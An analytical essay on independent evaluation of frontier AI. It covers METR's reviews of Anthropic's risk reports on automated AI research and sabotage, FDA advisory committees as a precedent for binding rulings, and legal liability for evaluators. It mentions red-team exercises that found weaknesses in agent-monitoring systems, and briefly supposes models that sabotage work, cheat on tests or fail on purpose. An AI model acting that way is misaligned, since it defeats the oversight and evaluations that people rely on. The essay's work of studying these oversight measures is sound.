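In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and an internal survey of how people used the model.

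METR published its review on 8 May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Much of the criticism concerned the survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

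In an invented example, a company asks 16 researchers whether a model could do their job. Fifteen say no and one does not reply. Even if those 15 are a random sample, as many as 18% of all the company's researchers might say yes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Counting the missing reply as a no lowers the limit only to 17%, so the miscount affects the statistics much less than the small sample does. But the miscount hides the possibility that the person who did not reply would have said yes.

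METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by greatly speeding up AI research, even before it could do all of that research itself. Six months later, METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about this kind of acceleration.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR published one review of the report it first received and another of the corrected version it expected, and recommended that people read the first. Without the first review, readers might never have learned what Anthropic had to correct.

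METR found that Anthropic had not made its case, but both considered the model safe. If METR's decision had been binding, the ruling would have depended on the type of scheme. A scheme based on safety cases would have stopped the model because the developer had not made its case. Under a scheme based on capability thresholds, Anthropic could have continued despite its poor report, because the test is whether the model is dangerous.

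An evaluator can doubt that a risk is "very low" without finding that the model has crossed a threshold. For example, an evaluator who put the chance of a crossing at 3% could decide that this isn't very low and still clear the model if the cut-off were 10%.

The most sensible ruling would probably have been to reject the argument, name the missing tests, hold the model for a short fixed period while someone ran them, and then decide on all the evidence. That would have worked in February for METR's tests, but not for the other evidence METR used, months of public use without a disaster, which cannot exist before a release. In March, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work, it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator ruling before release,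 or partway through training, would not have that evidence and could reasonably be stricter.

### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

In its November assessment, METR had to determine whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

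METR now had the kind of evidence the May review had lacked. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR was therefore analysing data that Anthropic had collected.

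The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

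Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue there had been a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in speed. The scores of the newer, unreleased models made that hard to believe.

METR's overall estimate, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, also drew on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the estimate. The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

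In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the polls could be consistent with METR's estimate of a mere doubling in overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, a formula like Greenblatt's implies that improving algorithms two to three times as fast, with no extra compute, takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, though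 she calls the figure very uncertain.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for the doubling. The baseline includes the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

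Anthropic applied this definition in its August risk report. In the public version, it sounded more confident than in the private one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its November review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

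The two organisations agreed on much of the evidence and on which answer was more likely. They differed more on what to say when a crossing was unlikely but possible. METR gave no figure, but "plausible" would usually mean more than 10%, which is the right cut-off if missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm. With that cut-off, researchers at either organisation could have believed that the models had probably not crossed the threshold and still have been obliged to rule that they had. In this case, writing down how to treat uncertainty might have changed the finding more than changing who made the decision.

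The right cut-off might be higher than 10% in this case. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and the threshold was meant as an early warning, so missing a crossing might have been less harmful than the nine-to-one ratio implies.

The October figures were closer still. If the interval around the 1.9 estimate is read as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, stretched on the upper side, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. But METR measured the speed-up against Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, the speed-up over Anthropic's fastest earlier progress would be smaller.

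Cotra did not work on the assessment and saw only the public version. The day after it appeared, she wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic reached the same answer on different grounds, telling prospective investors in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing was about the expected progress of the company's research, not a single model.

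METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing does not prove it. On 26 October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By then METR had finished its work but not published it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gives a company strong reasons to disclose a risk before someone else does.

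Findings based on past benchmark scores often come too late to be useful. A finding based on expectations can come in time, but it is harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

The finding did not require Anthropic to stop, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. At this threshold, its policy calls for more security research and alignment testing, and for closer internal monitoring, which includes keeping records of critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. Any delay would still depend on what Anthropic concluded about its rivals.

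### What Anthropic removed

The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The details about bottlenecks matter because METR found no bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further, and the public cannot check that finding without them.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights for this work than the ones it announced in October, probably because the work began before the announcement. Jurkovic and colleagues also did their October review under older terms, and they expected the terms to be different in future.

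Yet Anthropic removed nothing from that review, which it could have vetoed. It had narrower rights over the later assessment but removed most of the best evidence from it. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly light review only on the company's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on research data that competitors would have liked to see. So a developer's restraint over one document is a poor guide to how it will treat the evidence needed for a ruling on automated research.

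METR had not seen redactions this extensive before. In 2025 it had found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier risk report reasonable. It had also redacted parts of its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some details of a checklist on which OpenAI had confirmed certain assumptions, but Sato, who works at METR, wrote that this did not affect the conclusions. In early 2026 four companies took part in a joint risk assessment, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

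Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is also a serious safety argument, because a public account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help competitors do the same. But it doesn't justify withholding the details from a court or legislature, which could read them in private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

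Anthropic also limited what METR studied. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this and a conflict of interest of the kind Karpf had predicted. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

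### The reviews compared

METR's two reviews of sabotage risk were more favorable to Anthropic's evidence than the May review was. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete. In March 2026, METR again found the evidence generally clear, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

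| Review | Who asked for it | What METR saw | Was the evidence adequate? | Did METR agree with the conclusion? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Mostly | Yes | Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three |
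| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Unredacted report and other materials | Partly | Yes | Anthropic revised the report |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | The report and other non-public materials | No | Yes, because of other evidence | METR expected Anthropic to correct the report |
| November 2026: automated research by the July models | Anthropic | Private report, extensive internal data, interviews | The public version understated the acceleration | Yes on the risk, but METR thought a crossing plausible | Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expectations |

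METR never overturned Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but it found more to criticise as the models came closer to the thresholds. The early agreement is weak evidence that developers judge well, because almost any competent evaluator would have cleared models as limited as Opus 4. Only the November review concerned a close call, and in that review the evaluator's answer differed from the company's.

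Evaluators have found more when they could test a developer's systems. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting systems in use. Although these exercises tested safeguards, not capability thresholds, they found faults that the companies had missed. Reviewing a risk report mostly changes how much confidence its argument deserves.

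The most relevant case involving a government institute so far is the June dispute over the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kessler, CAISI was responsible for assessing the flaw. Because no reasons were published, outsiders could not compare CAISI's analysis with Anthropic's. The dispute was also about safeguards, so it cannot show whether a government body would have ruled differently on a threshold.

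Everything in the table comes from one evaluator and one developer, and that developer had invited the scrutiny. OpenAI has also cooperated, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the company's checklist answers increased METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5. But developers that expect an unfavourable review can choose not to ask for one, so the published reviews may make the industry look more careful than it is.

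None of these reviews could have forced a halt. When Anthropic opened its records, it risked at most an embarrassing publication. If METR had been able to stop Anthropic's training, the company would have had more reason to decline requests and dispute the method, and METR would have had more reason to hesitate before writing "plausible".

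## Should the ruling bind? Evidence from drug advisory committees

If METR's reviews had been binding, Anthropic would have had to obey them even when METR was wrong. A middle course would be to have outside experts vote in public on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and to let an official override the vote if they gave reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long done something similar. When it is unsure about a drug or medical device, it can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to vote. The votes and the agency's later decisions are public, so researchers can count how often officials depart from the advice, and in which direction.

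### How a committee works

The FDA controls most of the procedure for advisory committee meetings. It can call a meeting at any stage of a drug's review, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The agency sets the agenda and writes the questions, though the committee's chair can suggest others. Some meetings end without a vote.

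Most committee members are doctors, scientists and statisticians from outside government, who serve alongside patient and consumer representatives. The FDA recruits members through public notices and adds temporary ones who know the disease in question. Career staff used to handle appointments, but *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) cites three officials who said the White House now has to approve new members.

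The FDA checks members for financial ties and can waive a conflict if it needs the member's expertise. A spokesman for the health department told Lawrence that some members had received waivers for ongoing relationships with affected companies. The FDA has also checked some ties less closely than others. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study which found that these representatives often had links to groups that drug companies fund.

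A committee's answer depends partly on the question. In 2019 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial finished. The agency approved it anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). If the question had been whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, some members might have voted differently.

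The vote is only advice. The FDA says in its guidance that it "seriously considers" the vote, and McCaughan notes in *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees* that the agency has been eager to correct the "persistent misconception" that the vote is binding.

### What the agency did after the votes

Two studies compare committee votes with FDA decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or devices. The FDA departed from the vote in 22% of cases. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021, 219 of which included a vote on approving a new drug.

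The table separates votes for a product from votes against it. The breakdown for the first row comes from MedCity News and Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

| | Agreement after a vote in favour | Agreement after a vote against | Times the FDA was stricter | Times the FDA was laxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: all votes, within a year | 77% | 81% | 62 | 21 |
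| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, within a year | 85% | 88% | 22 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, by November 2022 | 97% | 67% | 5 | 20 |

The studies found similar results one year after the vote. The FDA usually followed the committee, and when it didn't, it was the more cautious of the two about three-quarters of the time. With longer follow-up, most disagreements went the other way, because the agency kept approving drugs whether the committee had voted for or against them. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against.

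Much of the agency's apparent strictness was therefore delay. New evidence may have appeared before many of the late approvals, so these were not overrides in the ordinary sense either. But the FDA seldom took that evidence back to the committee. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes. In six of them the committee reversed an earlier vote against the drug, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

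The record is different for votes on the safety of products already on sale. Zhang told Brennan that the FDA departed from 13 of 27 such votes, and in 12 of the 13 it failed to take the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and left out devices, found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26. The agency may tend to act on these warnings late, which would fit both results.

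The FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's vote when the committee was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no link between these departures and media coverage or members' conflicts of interest. Conflicts could still have had an effect by swaying the committee and the agency in the same direction.

A high rate of agreement between the agency and its committees is weak evidence that the committees have influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the agency or may just predict what it was going to do. The agency may also set up a meeting to favour the answer it wants, as critics accused it of doing with a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

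### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which the company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes a protein called beta-amyloid that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen tested it in two trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later it announced that a fuller analysis of one trial showed a benefit. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that patients on the high dose in that trial declined by 1.35 points on an 18-point scale in 18 months, against 1.74 on a placebo. The other trial found no significant benefit.

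The FDA put four questions to its committee in November 2020. The first was whether the successful trial, "viewed independently and without regard for" the failed one, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The last was whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

Members also objected to the meeting itself. Oakes (2020) reports in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that the FDA and Biogen supplied a joint briefing document, which made it hard to tell their views apart. The agency's statistician saw no compelling evidence of benefit but did not get to present. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided".

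On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on different grounds, using accelerated approval. This allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological marker, in this case beta-amyloid, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The committee had voted on a related question, whether there was strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, and five members said yes while six were uncertain. But nobody had asked it whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. According to *A review of public comments*, a study of the later Medicare decision, the members did not discuss accelerated approval because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency was not considering it.

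The agency did publish its reasons for switching to accelerated approval, in a memo to the committee's chairman dated the same day (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*). The memo acknowledged that the committee's meeting had not directly discussed that route. Three members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days (Buntz, 2021, *Three members of FDA advisory committee resign after aducanumab approval*). Knopman said he did not want to be part of a "sham process" (BioSpace, *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*). Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, said the agency owed the country "a detailed justification".

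Other institutions then limited the effect of the approval. Several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. A congressional investigation later found that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". In January 2024 Biogen discontinued the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, saying that neither decision was related to safety or efficacy (Biogen, 2024).

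The override may therefore have been wrong, but nobody finished the trial that would have shown whether it was. Lecanemab, a related drug that also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won FDA approval in 2023, which gives some support to the agency's theory that reducing amyloid helps patients. But aducanumab's failed trial and the trials of another amyloid drug found no clinical benefit despite similar reductions in amyloid. The procedural failure is clearer, because the agency asked the experts one question, got an answer it did not like, and then based its decision on a different question.

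The FDA has also followed equally lopsided votes. In July 2025 its advisers voted 10 to 1 that Otsuka and Lundbeck had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The agency rejected the application in September, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. The July meeting was the last committee meeting on a drug application for nine months.

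### The committees in 2025 and 2026

An agency that dislikes outside advice can also stop asking for it. Even before 2025, committees were reviewing far fewer drugs. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% over about a decade. By Daval and colleagues' count, meetings on drugs dropped from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, even though the agency followed the votes about as often as before.

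The decline then steepened. Lawrence counts 14 meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, and cites an analysis that found a 72% fall in meetings about drugs. In April 2025 the health department dismissed most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. That September the head of the FDA's drug centre said he was considering dropping meetings on individual drugs, which he thought unnecessary. He preferred to ask committees general questions, such as which outcomes trials should measure. Companies bore some of the cost. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, spent millions of dollars preparing for a September meeting that the agency cancelled in August. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

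The investment bank Jefferies calculated that the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes on drugs in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). The agency approved two drugs after votes against them and rejected one after a vote in favour. Seven votes are too few to show a change in behaviour, because three or more departures would happen by chance about 9% of the time if the true rate were still 16%. The fall in the number of meetings is much better evidence of a change.

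Drug advisory committee meetings resumed on 30 April 2026 with two cancer treatments. In July a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, small protein-like molecules, without substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, calls the vote a victory for health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. The previous week, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin for drug regulation professionals. The panel itself may have been the problem in this case, whereas defenders of the committees usually worry that officials will ignore a sound vote. Making the panel's votes binding would have made things worse.

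On 30 September the FDA began a nationwide search for new advisory committee members (FDA, 2026). An acting commissioner now has the power to override their advice. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

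Deciding whether an AI pause threshold has been crossed is similar to voting on a drug. In both cases, someone must answer yes or no, the company with the most at stake supplies much of the evidence, and competent people can interpret that evidence differently.

The yes-or-no form is more of a problem for AI, though. Suppose the rule is the 10% cut-off used earlier, and eleven experts each put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 20%. If asked whether the model has crossed, all eleven will say no, and the developer will carry on even though the agreed rule requires it to stop. Each expert should instead write down a probability, and the panel should compare the median with the cut-off. Zhang made a similar point about drugs when she told Brennan that counting a single vote misses the hesitation members express.

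Drug committees can also rely on a trial protocol, in which the company specifies before the trial what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Everyone can then see if the company later relies on something else. The inspector general used protocols to identify two questionable approvals, including aducanumab's, in which the FDA considered analyses outside the original plan. AI evaluators have no accepted equivalent. Without pre-registered criteria, an official who dislikes a finding can say that the evaluator ran the wrong test.

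There is also much less time to review an AI model than a drug. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its preliminary finding on the model. The FDA's median of 74 days covers only the wait after a favourable vote, and preparing for the vote takes months. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 60% in 74 days. A panel for AI would have to be a standing body that already had access to the developer's evidence, because a panel assembled for each model would usually be too late.

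Delay also has a different effect in AI, because a new drug stays off the market while the FDA decides, but an AI developer may already be using the model in its own research. The better parallel is a safety vote on a drug already on sale, after which the agency often took more than a year to act. In that time, a developer could have used the model to help build its successor.

When the FDA approved aducanumab against its advisory committee's advice, hospitals and Medicare could still refuse to use it or pay for it without having to prove the agency wrong. Customers could likewise refuse to buy a dangerous AI model, but that would not stop the company from using it internally or a single buyer from using it in an attack.

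The biggest difference is that an FDA official who overrides a committee does not own the drug. OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no power to block a release, so under that plan the developer could override advice about its own model. The FDA's agreement rates therefore cannot show how often a company would follow advice that goes against its own interests.

### Binding, overridable or hard to override

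Suppose, then, that a government official holds the power to override. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often the official is right when the two disagree. F and M are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Consider all the halts that the official lifts, and let w be the share of them in which the model really had crossed the threshold. Lifting a halt saves F if the evaluator was wrong and costs M if the evaluator was right. The power to lift halts therefore does more good than harm only if

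(1 − w)F > wM,

which means that w must be below F/(F + M), the same cut-off as for a pause. If that is 10%, the official has to be right in more than nine out of ten cases. An official who orders a halt after the evaluator has cleared a model needs to be right in only a little more than one case in ten. This is a good reason to make it easy to override an evaluator in order to stop and hard to override one in order to continue.

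| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ruling | No official can set aside an unwelcome halt | A mistaken ruling stands until the evaluator or a court corrects it |
| Override with published reasons | An official can quickly correct an error or act on secret intelligence | The official may answer a different question, or avoid asking the evaluator at all |
| Override only by a supermajority or a higher office | One person cannot lift a halt alone | It is slower, and gives little protection if one politician appoints everyone involved |

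A binding ruling would have kept aducanumab off the market, at least until Biogen had better evidence. It would also have blocked every drug the FDA approved after a negative vote, unless the agency had gone back to the committee. The six reversals in repeat votes suggest that experts change their minds on a second look. A binding scheme for AI would therefore need a quick way to bring new evidence to the evaluator. Evaluators also make mistakes, as METR did in its time-horizon analysis, and a developer should not have to stay paused because of an error the evaluator admits.

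*FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that in a survey of more than 400 committee members, 94% wanted the FDA to have a process for explaining decisions that go against their advice. Aducanumab shows that explanations are not enough. The FDA published reasons on the day it approved the drug, but they would have carried more weight if the agency had first put the question about amyloid to the committee. An AI scheme could require officials who want to rely on new grounds to take them to the evaluator before ruling. For instance, if an official accepts that a model has crossed a threshold but wants to lift the halt because its safeguards are good enough, the evaluator should get to assess those safeguards first.

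None of this helps if the official can avoid consulting the evaluator. Reaching an alert threshold or starting a training run above a certain size should automatically trigger a review. The evaluator's members should serve fixed terms, and the question they answer should come from the pre-registered criteria. The FDA's committees lack most of these protections, and officials have used their discretion over whether to hold a meeting far more than their power to override a vote.

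The inspector general came close to recommending the third design. It found concerns about 3 of 24 accelerated approvals, in a sample that deliberately included drugs with a troubled history. It then advised the FDA to define when a council of the agency's senior officials must weigh in. According to BioPharma Dive, the trigger could be significant concerns from an advisory committee. The council would only have given advice, but the FDA rejected the idea, and the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented in May 2026.

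A supermajority requirement protects a ruling only if the people voting are independent. Suppose five officials can lift a halt if at least four of them agree, and each has a 50% chance of wanting to lift it. If they decide independently, they will lift it about 19% of the time, compared with 50% under a simple majority. If all five do what the president wants, the supermajority requirement makes no difference.

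Another option is to apply the supermajority requirement to the experts. Their ruling would bind if at least two-thirds of them agreed. If fewer did, an official could override it by giving reasons. The vote of 10 out of 11 against aducanumab would have bound the FDA, but the vote of 8 out of 13 (62%) on selinexor would not have. The FDA already departs from divided committees more often than from united ones. For AI, the vote would count the members who put the probability above the agreed cut-off.

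This last arrangement seems the best of these for thresholds where missing a crossing could be catastrophic, provided nobody with an interest in the answer picks the experts. The peptide vote shows why that condition matters. An official could still order a halt at any time by publishing reasons, but could lift one only if the panel was divided, and only on grounds the panel had already considered. The halt would stay in force while the official decided, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks so that the official could not extend it by doing nothing.

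## Who is liable when an evaluator's ruling is wrong?

When an expert panel can keep a model halted, other people may be hurt if it misses a threshold crossing, and the developer loses revenue if it raises a false alarm. Either mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and fear of being sued could change how an evaluator rules.

Courts have little experience with AI evaluators, but they have long heard cases involving people who certify company accounts, ships, medical implants and aircraft. A hypothetical case helps show how those precedents might apply. An American nonprofit with $20 million in assets evaluates a Californian developer's model under a contract that requires ten tests for biological weapons ability. In one version, the nonprofit skips a test and clears the model, and an attacker uses the model to make a pathogen that kills people and shuts businesses. In the other, a scoring fault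 makes harmless answers look dangerous, and the resulting three-month halt costs the developer $600 million.

| Error | Who could sue | Theory | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | People who were injured, or their families | Negligence | The evaluator owed them a duty of care, tested carelessly and so caused the injury |
| Miss | Investors, lenders or insurers who relied on the ruling | Negligent misrepresentation | The evaluator carelessly made a false statement, meant for them, and they lost money by reasonably relying on it |
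| Miss or false alarm | The developer | Breach of contract | The evaluator did not do what it promised, and the contract allows damages for the resulting loss |
| False alarm | The developer | Disparagement | The evaluator published a false statement of fact about the model, knowing it was false or not caring, and this cost the developer sales |
| False alarm | The developer | Interference with business | The evaluator deliberately and wrongfully disrupted the developer's dealings with its customers |

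### Financial losses: accountants and rating agencies

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that a New York rubber importer was worth more than $1 million, when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. One lender, Ultramares, relied on a copy and lost its money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not recover for carelessness alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo did not want accountants to face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which could succeed if the accountants had not genuinely believed what they certified.

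Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and alleged that the company had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires an audit so that shareholders can supervise the company's managers, not so that investors can decide what to buy.

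Both cases would protect the nonprofit from people who bought the developer's shares after reading that its model was safe. *Caparo* would protect it less against the attacker's victims. A threshold ruling exists to protect the people a dangerous model could injure, so they can argue much more convincingly than investors that the evaluator was working for their benefit. The businesses that had to close would probably recover nothing, at least in California. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim for lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage.

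Cases against credit rating agencies show where this protection ends. CalPERS, a Californian pension fund, put $1.3 billion into three top-rated investment vehicles that later collapsed. In 2014, a Californian appeal court let its claim against the agencies for negligent misrepresentation go ahead, partly because they had issued the ratings for a small group of investors. Standard & Poor's and Moody's later settled for a combined $255 million. An Australian court also held Standard & Poor's liable to a group of local councils that lost most of the money they had put into a product it had rated AAA. An AI evaluator would run a similar risk if it let a developer show its ruling to a particular bank or insurer to get a loan or insurance.

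### Injuries: ships, implants and a home-built aircraft

American courts are more willing to hold an inspector liable for physical injury. Under the "Good Samaritan" rule, someone who takes on a task that protects others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for instance if the careless work increases the danger or someone relies on it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The English case *Perrett v. Collins* (1998) is closer to an evaluator's ruling on AI. An inspector for a private flying association certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care.

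Cases about ship classification societies, which inspect ships for their owners, have had mixed results. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts found that the Italian society RINA had carelessly renewed the ship's certificate despite signs of serious corrosion. The courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and held it jointly liable, with the oil company Total and others, for about €200 million. France's highest court upheld both rulings in 2012.

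The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002 and caused an even larger spill. Spain went to court in New York to sue the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship. In 2012 a federal appeal court ruled for the Bureau because Spain had no adequate evidence of recklessness, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The court did not decide whether the Bureau owed Spain any duty. The two cases suggest that an evaluator's liability could depend heavily on where the victims sue.

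The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German body that certified its quality system. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. But if it had evidence that the implants might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. Thousands of women also sued TÜV in France. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, the highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, and another appeal court held TÜV negligent in 2021.

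Under the standard in *Schmitt*, an AI evaluator would not have to assume that a developer was lying. But if a model cheated on a test, or its transcripts suggested that it was failing on purpose, the evaluator would have to investigate before clearing the model.

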